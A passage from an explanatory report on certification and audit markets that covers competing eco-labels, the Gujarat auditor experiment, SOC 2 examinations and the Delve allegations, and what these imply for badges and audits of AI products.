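| Group's standard | 9 | – | 9 |
| Industry's standard | – | 2.16 | 1.53 |
| Firms with the group's label | 16 | – | 8 |
| Firms with the industry's label | – | 43 | 42 |
| Total improvement | 140 | 94 | 140 |

The industry's easier label draws some firms away from the strict one. A firm with a cost of 0.2 gains 0.50 from the strict label and 0.62 from the easier one, which brings in less money but costs much less to earn, so the firm switches. Its improvement falls from 9 units to 1.53, even though it could have met the higher standard at a profit. But a firm with a cost of 0.5 would lose money on the strict label and gains 0.16 from the easier one, so it makes an improvement it would not otherwise have made.

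In this example the two effects cancel exactly. In simulations with other patterns of costs, Fischer and Lyon found that adding the industry's label could raise or lower total improvement. The industry always set a lower standard when it had a rival than when it was alone. When the environmental group lowered its standard to win firms back, total improvement always fell. When it raised its standard to get more from the firms that stayed, the total could rise or fall.

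Competition between labels helped most when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not. The strict label could then serve those few while the easy one attracted some of the rest. Competition did the most harm when firms' costs were similar, because both labels then competed for the same firms. Fischer and Lyon therefore suggest that a second label may be useful early in an industry's development and harmful later, as cheaper methods spread. Industry profits were higher with both labels in every case, so an industry has a reason to launch its own label whether or not it helps anyone else.

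### Labels that buyers cannot judge

Buyers often don't know how strict a label is. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) counts 363 environmental labels in one directory: 209 run by non-governmental organizations, 59 by industry groups, 53 by governments and 42 by for-profit firms. A buyer who sees an unfamiliar label has to judge the product and the label at the same time.

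Suppose a buyer thinks a label is equally likely to be strict, so that only good products pass, or easy, so that every product passes. The buyer also thinks a vendor's product has an 80% chance of being good. If the vendor displays the label, the buyer's confidence in the product rises to 89%, and the buyer's estimate of the chance that the label is strict falls to 44%. If confidence in the product had started at 20%, it would rise only to 33%, and the estimate for the label would fall to 17%, because the buyer would mostly conclude that a label this vendor can get must be easy.

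Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join any club that would have him as a member. It does the most harm to the sellers who could gain the most from a good label. If the buyer knew the label was strict, the label would take the doubtful vendor from 20% to 100%. A good product from an unknown or distrusted company therefore benefits little from passing a hard test if buyers can't tell that the test is hard.

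The effect also gives reputable firms a reason to avoid sharing a label with disreputable ones. The buyer's confidence in the reputable vendor falls from 89% to 83% if both vendors carry the same label. In the model of Harbaugh and colleagues, reputable firms try to avoid labels that disreputable firms carry, while disreputable firms try to copy the labels of reputable ones. Buyers therefore learn less about a label's standard from seeing which companies carry it than they might expect.

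Adding more labels makes this worse. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 60% of products are good, and that each vendor can show one label. If there is only one label, with an even chance of being easy enough for any vendor to get, a labeled product is 75% likely to be good. With five such labels, there is a 97% chance that at least one is that easy. If buyers can't tell the five apart, a label raises their confidence that a product is good only from 60% to 61%.

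Harbaugh and colleagues found that buyers can learn more when they expect every eligible firm to carry one particular label, even if it isn't the strictest. A missing label then counts against a seller. A government can get a similar result by making one label compulsory. Harbaugh and colleagues note that their model best fits consumer goods, because business customers have more reason to find out what a standard means.

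### Two labels for wood

The best-documented rivalry between labels is in forestry. Environmental groups including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund helped start the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a forest convention. A year later, the American timber and paper industry's association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility. In 2005, FSC's supporters took out a full-page newspaper advertisement calling SFI a "greenwashing effort".

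Whether the competition raised or lowered standards depends partly on what researchers measure. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the two American standards on 48 issues, such as clearcutting and logging near streams, from 2008 to 2016. The range of issues each standard covered hardly changed. Both became more prescriptive, with more specific mandatory requirements, but FSC's standard, already the stronger of the two, did so faster, so the gap between them grew.

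SFI's new requirements were also less likely to cost firms money, and many may have benefited them. On Indigenous peoples' rights, for instance, FSC required logging companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent, while SFI required only a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights. Both standards address the issue, which helps explain why other observers see little difference between them. Congressional Research Service analysts describe the two programs as very similar in many ways, and Asparagus Magazine's *Cutting into the Controversial World of Forest Certification* reports that they have grown more alike over time.

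SFI and FSC have clearly come to match on auditing. Both require audits by accredited outside certifiers, according to a comparison by SFI (2023). SFI has an interest in looking similar to FSC, but this claim is easy to check.

Competition may have pushed SFI to tighten its rules. In KSL's *Timber group updates green label forestry standards*, Cashore said that SFI and FSC were competing intensely for adherents. Large buyers may also have mattered, because a scheme that loses sales when an important buyer rejects its label has a reason to improve. LEED, the main American rating system for green buildings, favored FSC wood, and BuildingGreen's *Certified Wood* asked whether SFI could show that its revised standard was just as good. However, Judge-Lord and colleagues didn't test what caused the changes. When both programs began to address carbon emissions in 2010, for example, one may have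 been copying the other, or both may have been responding to the same public concern. The study also covers only written rules, not how strictly auditors applied them.

FSC's supporters still worry about companies choosing the easier label. The environmental group NRDC argues in *P&G and its Suppliers’ Words Undercut FSC* that suppliers have little reason to meet FSC's rules if customers praise them for using SFI. It adds that FSC certifies only a fraction as much Canadian forest as SFI does. NRDC is campaigning for FSC, but its argument closely matches Fischer and Lyon's example, in which a firm that could profitably meet the strict standard chooses the easy one.

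### Which of these conditions hold for AI badges

These findings come from websites, chemicals and wood, so applying them to AI requires inference. Some of the conditions that weakened those badges seem to be present in the AI market. A vendor whose agent would fail AIUC-1's attack tests can still apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or Nemko's mark, neither of which requires independent testing of the product. A vendor that would pass AIUC-1 may also choose one of these if its customers don't know the difference. New marks also keep appearing, which makes it harder for buyers to learn what each one means.

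Adverse selection is harder to predict. A little-known startup has more to gain from a badge than OpenAI does, but it is not necessarily less safe. If large customers demand a badge from every supplier, good and bad vendors will both apply, and the applicants will be close to the market average. The risk of adverse selection is greatest for badges that are cheap, optional and based on the vendor's own answers, as TRUSTe's largely was.

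TRUSTe's history is also a reason not to judge a new scheme by its first members. Well-known companies such as KPMG and Harvey hold AIUC-1 certificates, and their names may lead buyers to trust later holders they know much less about. Unlike TRUSTe, AIUC tests agents every quarter, so it does not have to wait for complaints. This safeguard will work only if AIUC is willing to withdraw certificates from paying customers.

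Competition between AI schemes might still do some good. If only a few vendors can pass hostile testing at a reasonable cost, an easier scheme could persuade others to make some improvements. Many buyers of AI products are businesses, which can ask for the report behind a badge. A hospital group or government agency that accepted only badges based on product testing could also give weaker schemes a reason to add such testing, as LEED may have done for wood certification.

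Researchers could measure adverse selection in AI much as Edelman did for websites. They would run the same undisclosed attack prompts against agents with and without a badge and compare the failure rates. If the rates were 10% and 20%, they would need about 200 agents per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare agents with similar tools and access, since an agent that can issue refunds and read email has more ways to fail than one that only answers questions.

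## Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor can be independent of a seller in the ISO/IEC sense and still have good reason to please that seller. In most schemes the seller chooses the assessment firm, pays it, decides which products and risks it will examine, and can hire a different firm next year. This can affect the result even if nobody falsifies anything. An AI vendor can get quotes from three firms, ask how each treats a failed test, and hire the most lenient. It can also leave its riskiest feature out of the assessment.

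Suppose an audit firm charges a vendor $50,000 a year and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If a critical report would lose the client, a lenient one protects $250,000 in fees. If there is a 2% chance that anyone will discover the leniency, the firm still gains on average unless exposure would cost it more than $12.5 million.

*Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* calls the conflict of interest "a structural feature" of any private scheme in which the audited party pays the auditor. Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed studies of financial, regulatory and factory auditors. They found that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, can sell it other services, or face more competition.

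### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with real audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured emissions on three visits and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

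The system already had safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants chose their auditors and paid them, on average, about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably reported measurements they had not taken.

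The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
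- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported under each system with what the plants emitted.

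### What the new rules changed

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors also put 73% of their particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

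The table gives approximate results for all pollutants at the end of the second year.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

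The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never failed a compliant plant, as assumed in the last two rows, the likelihood ratio of a passing reading rose from about 1.5 to about 7. That increase is most of the difference between the lax and strict schemes described earlier.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 active firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported far more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors therefore don't explain the change. These firms already knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it.

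About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator mostly keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

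### Why no single rule gets the credit

The experiment tested all the new rules as one package, because there were too few plants to test each rule separately. Some of the rules might also do little alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor who faces checks still has a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment won't produce good measurements if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them.

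There are some hints about the effects of the reform's separate parts. Auditors' pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, after drifting down for a year. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently checked one of their clients. But the researchers randomized neither change, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

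### Fixed fees and factory audits

In New York's vehicle emissions testing, the government set the fee, but customers chose which garage tested their cars. During the period studied, a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 in the rest of the state. Since garages couldn't compete on price, they could try to win customers by passing their cars, and a loyal customer's future repairs could be worth thousands of dollars.

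*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Since the average pass rate was 93%, this means that garages passed a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Over four years this came to at least 39,000 extra passes.

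Nearby garages did not raise pass rates at facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. The effect was concentrated in cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Both findings suggest that garages were competing by being lenient. But Bennett and colleagues caution that the results don't definitively show causation, because garages don't choose their locations at random.

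In global supply chains, either the supplier or its customer may pay for a factory audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when everyone on it was male. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might run better factories, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment, but it is consistent with the results from Gujarat.

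### The White House accord

Six large AI companies are due to hire auditors under an accord with the White House, announced on September 29, 2026, that leaves these questions open. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work.

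The accord set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the government in December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
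| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract. It also has to hire the auditor a month before its standards for the controls are due. The standards are internal, so the company presumably writes them and may choose both the auditor and much of what the auditor checks.

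Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, has criticized the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. For example, a firm might help design a developer's safety controls, agree to a narrow scope, and then issue a favorable report that customers take as an endorsement of the whole system.

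Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai discloses, so it would probably gain if the government required qualified assessors. The criticism is still correct. The remedies Desai lists are minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, but a developer could satisfy all four and still choose, pay and replace its own auditor.

### State laws and independent verification organizations

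Several American states are trying to decide who may call themselves an AI auditor. Their proposals often use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for an outside body that examines a developer's internal systems to check that the developer follows the law and its own safety procedures. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes four measures that states enacted in 2026.

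| State | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for IVOs |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or doing audits |
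| Virginia | HB 797 | Directs a state commission to study and recommend a licensing system for IVOs |

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits, and California in controlling who can do them. A federal discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also includes a subtitle on independent verification. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, gave input on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, so it isn't a neutral judge of their value.

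Under all the provisions it describes, the developer still chooses the auditor. Registers and licenses can keep out incompetent firms, but certification didn't make Gujarat's auditors reliable. California's register could achieve more if the state checked a sample of each auditor's work and removed auditors whose results proved unreliable.

The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. But Andersen signed off on them despite having an excellent reputation to protect. Its collapse may have frightened other auditors, but it came too late to help anyone who had relied on its opinion of Enron.

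### The British plan to grow the market

The British government has treated AI assurance partly as an industry to build. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It predicts that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Outside assessors are still a fairly small part of the market, which also includes firms that help developers check their own systems.

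The roadmap presents third-party assurance as a way to independently verify that AI systems are trustworthy. More assurance firms would increase capacity and probably lower prices for buyers and sellers. However, evidence from New York's garages suggests that more competition can also make inspectors more lenient when the party under inspection chooses them. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so the plans in it may change.

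### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the seller assigns the assessor | Part of the successful Gujarat package | Someone has to run the system, and sellers can't pick a specialist |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | Part of the Gujarat package, but fixed fees alone did not stop leniency in New York | Gujarat's fee was almost twice what plants normally paid |
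| Rotation of assessors | Factory auditors reported fewer violations on return visits, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | Each new assessor has to learn the product |
| Random re-checks | Part of the Gujarat package, with some sign of a separate effect | A second set of tests for a sample of audits |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors in Gujarat reported more pollution once it began | Needs a reliable second measurement |
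| Accreditation or licensing | Better-trained factory auditors reported more violations, but certified auditors in Gujarat still filed false reports | Fees and oversight, which weigh most on small assessors |

The strongest evidence is for combining three measures: assigning auditors, paying them centrally and re-checking their work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though they call these figures far from definitive. In every existing audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, so an AI scheme that adopted all three measures would be unusual.

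Re-checks would be the easiest part to add to existing AI schemes. If a second audit costs as much as the first, re-checking a random 20% of audits raises the total cost by a fifth. An assessor who falsifies one report has a 20% chance of having it re-checked, but one who falsifies 15 has a 96% chance of having at least one re-checked. For re-checks to work, the scheme has to drop assessors who fail them. AIUC could do this because it decides who may audit against AIUC-1, but it also has its own reasons to want more certified agents.

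Rotation and accreditation look less promising on their own, because Gujarat had versions of both while its auditors were inventing readings. They may still be useful additions, since an accreditor can exclude firms that don't know how to test an AI agent, and a new assessor may notice problems that the previous one had stopped reporting.

Buyers could also hire the assessor themselves. Twenty hospitals that used the same AI assistant could share a $60,000 assessment for $3,000 each, and the assessor would have to satisfy them instead of the vendor. The vendor would have to cooperate, and other hospitals might wait for a free copy of the results. But some evidence supports giving buyers control. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones.

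### Expertise and access

Sellers have a reasonable argument for choosing their own assessors. An AI developer probably knows which firms can test its product competently and which it can trust with its code and security weaknesses. A firm picked at random might never have tested an agent that issues refunds, and could miss problems that a specialist would find. A developer may also give more access to an assessor it trusts.

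The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and how little agreement there is about the main risks. Pollution audits were simpler because the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures. An AI agent can respond differently to the same prompt, and two competent testers may try different attacks, so a gap between two AI assessments would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than a gap between two pollution audits. Paying assessors for agreement might also discourage them from trying new attacks. A re-check would work better if the assessor kept its exact prompts and settings, so that someone else could run the same test many times.

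Expertise is a reason to restrict who can do the assessment, but the vendor doesn't have to make the final choice. A scheme could approve ten firms with the right skills and assign one at random, letting the vendor object to any that also work for a competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. An AI assessor appointed for three years, on a fee the vendor couldn't change, would have time to learn the product and wouldn't have to worry about renewal until the term ended.

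## SOC 2 reports and the market for fast audits

SOC 2 has several of the safeguards that critics want for AI audits, including licensing, professional standards and peer review. But the vendor chooses and pays the accountant, and many vendors now find one through a software company that promises a quick process. In 2026, an anonymous writer accused one of these companies, Delve, of producing reports that nobody had properly checked.

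### How an examination works

The vendor's managers begin by describing the system they want examined, including the product, the staff and suppliers behind it, and the data it handles. They then choose the criteria, which almost always cover security and can also cover any of four other areas, such as privacy. They also list their controls, the specific things the company does to meet the criteria, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within one working day. Finally, they sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls work.

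The accountant then tests the controls. For the departing employees, this could mean picking 25 names at random from a list of everyone who left and comparing the dates they left with the dates their accounts closed. If two accounts stayed open for a month, the accountant records this in the report as an exception. But if the company closes 5% of accounts late, a sample of 25 has a 28% chance of missing all the late ones.

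There are two types of SOC 2 report, and a company can also order a public summary called a SOC 3 report.

| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's conclusion | The description is fair and the controls are suitably designed | The same, and the controls also worked | The controls worked |
| Time covered | One date | A period, usually three to twelve months | Usually a period |
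| Tests and results | No tests of whether the controls worked over time | Listed for each control | Left out |
| Who may read it | Customers and others who know the system well enough | The same | Anyone |

A company could introduce a good rule on Monday for closing departing employees' accounts and get a Type 1 report dated Tuesday, before anyone had left. A Type 2 report would show whether staff followed the rule over a period. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers a full year, so it must be a Type 2. Many trust pages, however, show only the SOC 2 logo, which is the same for both types.

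### Why "SOC 2 certified" is the wrong phrase

At the end, the accountant gives an opinion. A clean, or "unqualified", opinion means the controls met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion means they met the criteria except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they did not meet them. The accountant can also decline to give an opinion if there is too little evidence. The accountant can still give a clean opinion after finding a few exceptions, since another control may have covered the gap.

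A company with an adverse opinion can therefore truthfully tell customers that it has a SOC 2 report. This is one reason accountants object to "SOC 2 certified", which suggests that the company passed a test. They also object to "SOC 2 compliant". *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy*, points out that accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations. The accountant only gives an opinion on controls that the company selected.

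### What a clean report can leave out

Suppose a hospital is buying an AI assistant that records consultations and writes notes, and the vendor has a clean Type 2 report. The hospital cares most about what happens to the recordings, but the vendor may not have included the privacy criteria. The system description may also leave out a new agent that books appointments and cover only the note-taking product, even though both appear on the same web page.

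Another common gap is that a vendor can exclude a supplier's controls from the examination, as long as the report discloses this. If the assistant sends every recording to another company's AI model, the accountant may have checked that the vendor reviews that company's SOC 2 report each year, but not tested how the company stores or deletes the recordings. Reports also often list tasks that customers must do themselves, such as removing access for former staff. A hospital that doesn't read this list may assume that the vendor does them.

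Even a broad SOC 2 examination covers the company's controls more than its AI's behavior. A company with a clean report could still offer an assistant that sometimes invents a drug allergy. Attack tests like those for AIUC-1 are not a standard part of SOC 2.

A buyer who has the report and knows what to look for can find all of this in it. But an accountant restricts a SOC 2 report to readers who understand the system and the service, so the public sees a logo or a SOC 3 summary, neither of which shows the individual tests and exceptions.

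### How software companies entered the market

The AICPA established SOC reports in 2011. As more large customers began asking their suppliers for one, startups came to need a report to sell their products. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*, describes the billboards and LED truck that the compliance company Scytale hired during New York's tech week in June. The advertisements were aimed at AI startups and described a prospective customer who had just asked for SOC 2 when the startup didn't have it.

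Scytale is one of dozens of companies that sell compliance-automation platforms. Vanta, one of the best-known, reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in April 2026, according to Fortune. A platform typically connects to a company's cloud accounts and other systems, collects evidence about its controls, and supplies draft policies. It shows the results on a dashboard that the accountant can also use.

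Most platform companies are not accounting firms, so they can't sign a SOC 2 report. Some refer customers to accountants, and others have built networks of accounting firms, often small, to do the examinations. Startups therefore often deal with the platform first, and it sets their expectations about price and speed before an accountant has seen the system. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some platforms promise results within weeks or even hours, and their marketing sometimes refers to thousands of reports a year. If a firm with ten examiners signed 2,000 reports a year, each examiner would have to finish almost one every working day.

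### The case for automation

Platform companies argue that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper to prepare for and open to more companies. Some critics partly agree. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, credits the tools with showing accountants how to use newer technology with their clients. Before these tools, a client might have sent an accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, which took time to produce and could be out of date.

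Automation can also improve the evidence. A platform that reads the security settings of all 400 of a company's laptops every day gives an accountant more evidence than 25 screenshots taken once. A ten-person startup with good security shouldn't lose a contract to a larger competitor with worse security because it can't afford the paperwork.

How far the price can fall without harming the examination depends on where the savings come from. Suppose an examination takes 120 hours, with 70 spent collecting and sorting evidence and 50 on planning, testing and judgment. Software that cuts the 70 hours to ten would halve the cost without reducing the accountant's 50 hours. If the price fell by 80% at the same hourly rate, it would pay for only 24 hours. Ten of those would still go to evidence, leaving the accountant 14 for planning, testing and judgment.

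Accountants say something like this is happening. Linton reports intense pressure on fees at mid-sized firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says any five reports from some firms are identical except for the client's logo. The article also warns that a rushed accountant may rely too much on asking the client's staff whether a control works. These people earn money from slower, more expensive examinations, so they are not neutral, and they give no figures on how many reports are poor.

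If the accountants are right, the damage also extends to careful firms. In the market used in earlier examples, with 60 good products and 40 bad ones, a buyer could be 92% confident that a product that passed a strict check was good. Suppose half of the 36 bad vendors that fail the strict check then get a clean report from a lenient accountant. If buyers can't tell the two kinds of report apart, their confidence falls to 69%.

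### When the platform controls the work

An accountant who depends on a platform for clients has a stronger reason to be lenient than one who depends only on the client. Suppose a small firm gets 300 examinations a year from one platform at $4,000 each. The firm may lose $4,000 a year if a critical report annoys one client, but $1.2 million a year if several critical reports annoy the platform. The platform wants its customers to get clean reports quickly because that is what it advertised.

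The AICPA addressed these arrangements in April 2026 in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, which applies its ethics code to accountants who work with platforms. It warns them about several kinds of contract term and business practice:

- The accountant gets a large share of its clients from one platform, or works with that platform exclusively.
- The platform sells the examination as part of a package and sets or changes the accountant's fee.
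- The platform imposes a deadline regardless of how much work the accountant thinks is necessary.
- The platform has a right to observe the audit or sit in on the accountant's discussions with the client.
- The accountant has to pay the platform for access to evidence.
- A clause against "disparaging" the platform stops the accountant from telling the client about a problem.

The code also bars accountants from promising a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate" in advertising, or letting a platform make the promise for them.

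Few of these arrangements automatically break the code. The accountant has to judge how serious the threat to independence is, reduce it to an acceptable level, and turn down the work if that isn't possible. A firm that gets most of its income from one platform is poorly placed to judge its own independence. The code binds accountants, not platform companies, so the AICPA can influence the platforms only through the firms that work with them.

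### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. They promised to use AI agents to get companies through SOC 2 and similar frameworks in days. By July 2025 investors valued the company at $300 million. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an account for the business magazine Inc., the company reported more than 1,000 customers in January 2026, including several AI startups.

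In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email. The sender had found a public spreadsheet with links to customers' audit reports, and claimed that Delve was writing the reports itself. Kaushik told customers that someone had made the spreadsheet public by mistake, that the links led to drafts, and that their final reports were valid.

On March 18, 2026, a writer using the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve*, a much longer accusation. The writer claims to work for a former Delve customer and to have investigated with people from other customers. The writer mainly alleges that Delve wrote the accountants' conclusions and that the accountants signed them without doing real checks (DeepDelver, 2026).

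This would defeat the purpose of a SOC 2 report. The vendor is supposed to write the system description and can get help with the list of controls, but the accountant has to choose and run the tests and write the conclusions. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's customers supplied only a signature, a description of two or three paragraphs, a network diagram and an organization chart, and that almost everything else came from a template. Some customers' drafts already contained the tests, the results and the final opinion before the customers had filled in their parts.

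DeepDelver searched 494 leaked SOC 2 drafts for a sentence about security software on employees' devices and found it in 493. Other standard sentences, including one with a grammatical error, were about as common. This shows that the drafts came from the same template, but not how much of the remaining text was the same. The most widely repeated figure, that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, therefore goes beyond what the analysis showed. The number has also changed as people repeated it, and a lawsuit now alleges at least 494 "fabricated" reports.

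A less well-known but more damaging finding concerns the 259 leaked drafts of Type 2 reports, in which the accountant is supposed to test how controls worked over several months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the company's procedure for deleting a departing customer's data could not be tested because no customer had left. If each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be roughly one in 600,000.

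All 259 drafts also stated that the company had had no security incidents and no significant changes to the roles of key staff. They listed cyber insurance as a control but said it could not be tested because no incident had occurred. An accountant can check for insurance by reading the policy, even without an incident, so whoever wrote that result probably had not thought about the test.

DeepDelver also says that new customers could publish a trust page listing a full set of security measures before doing any compliance work. The page for DeepDelver's employer listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that never took place. According to DeepDelver, Delve's platform also supplied finished board minutes, a list of ten standard risks and three practice "security incidents", which customers could accept with a click. Delve allegedly filled in records of training and background checks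 for some employees who had done nothing.

The price was also low. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, and eventually offered it for $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the rate would have been only $30 an hour.

DeepDelver also admits that their employer had no time to rewrite policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway. When Delve's software gave false answers to another company's security questionnaire, the employer kept quiet to win the deal.

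### Delve's reply

Delve denied the accusations two days later. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve does not do audits or issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and give the final opinions. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve attributed the similar wording to common standards and the auditors' own templates, and described its board minutes and policies as starting points that customers were responsible for correcting.

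In early April the founders apologized for falling short of their own standards as the company grew, but they still rejected the accusations. Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that someone had bought Delve's product under false pretenses, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign. Kaushik also wrote that the posts mixed invented claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

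Delve also removed some firms from its auditor network, stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work, and promised customers direct contact with their auditors. It offered every active customer a free second audit and a free penetration test. It described the SOC 2 auditors for this work as "AICPA-accredited", but states license accountants, and the AICPA does not accredit them for SOC 2. The AICPA's ethics guidance, published around the same time, gives "AICPA-approved" as an example of a misstated credential.

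### How strong the evidence is

Delve's explanation is fairly plausible for the lists of controls. Companies that follow the same criteria and use the same software will often have the same controls, and other platforms use templates too. The explanation is much less plausible for the test results, which should depend on what happened at each company.

Delve's own account also supports part of the accusation. The company wrote that it gave customers a draft report to edit and that the auditors tested the controls afterwards, so a draft existed before the tests, as DeepDelver claimed. That could be harmless if the draft contained placeholder results and the auditors replaced them with real ones, but it would be serious if they signed the placeholders. To find out which happened, someone would have to compare the leaked drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' records of their tests.

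Whether the leaked documents are real matters more than how DeepDelver got them. Delve may be right that the data was stolen, and Sherry reports speculation that DeepDelver is connected to a competitor. But Kaushik confirmed in December that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports, so the drafts seem to be real even if the leaker had bad motives. DeepDelver's stories about sales calls and false employee records are harder to verify.

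A named customer's account gives some support to the complaint that customers adopted policies they weren't following. Wispr Flow, which makes voice-dictation software, found gaps "between policy and implementation" in an internal review and then moved to another platform. Many companies would find some gaps if they looked, and this doesn't show that an auditor signed a false report.

### What happened next

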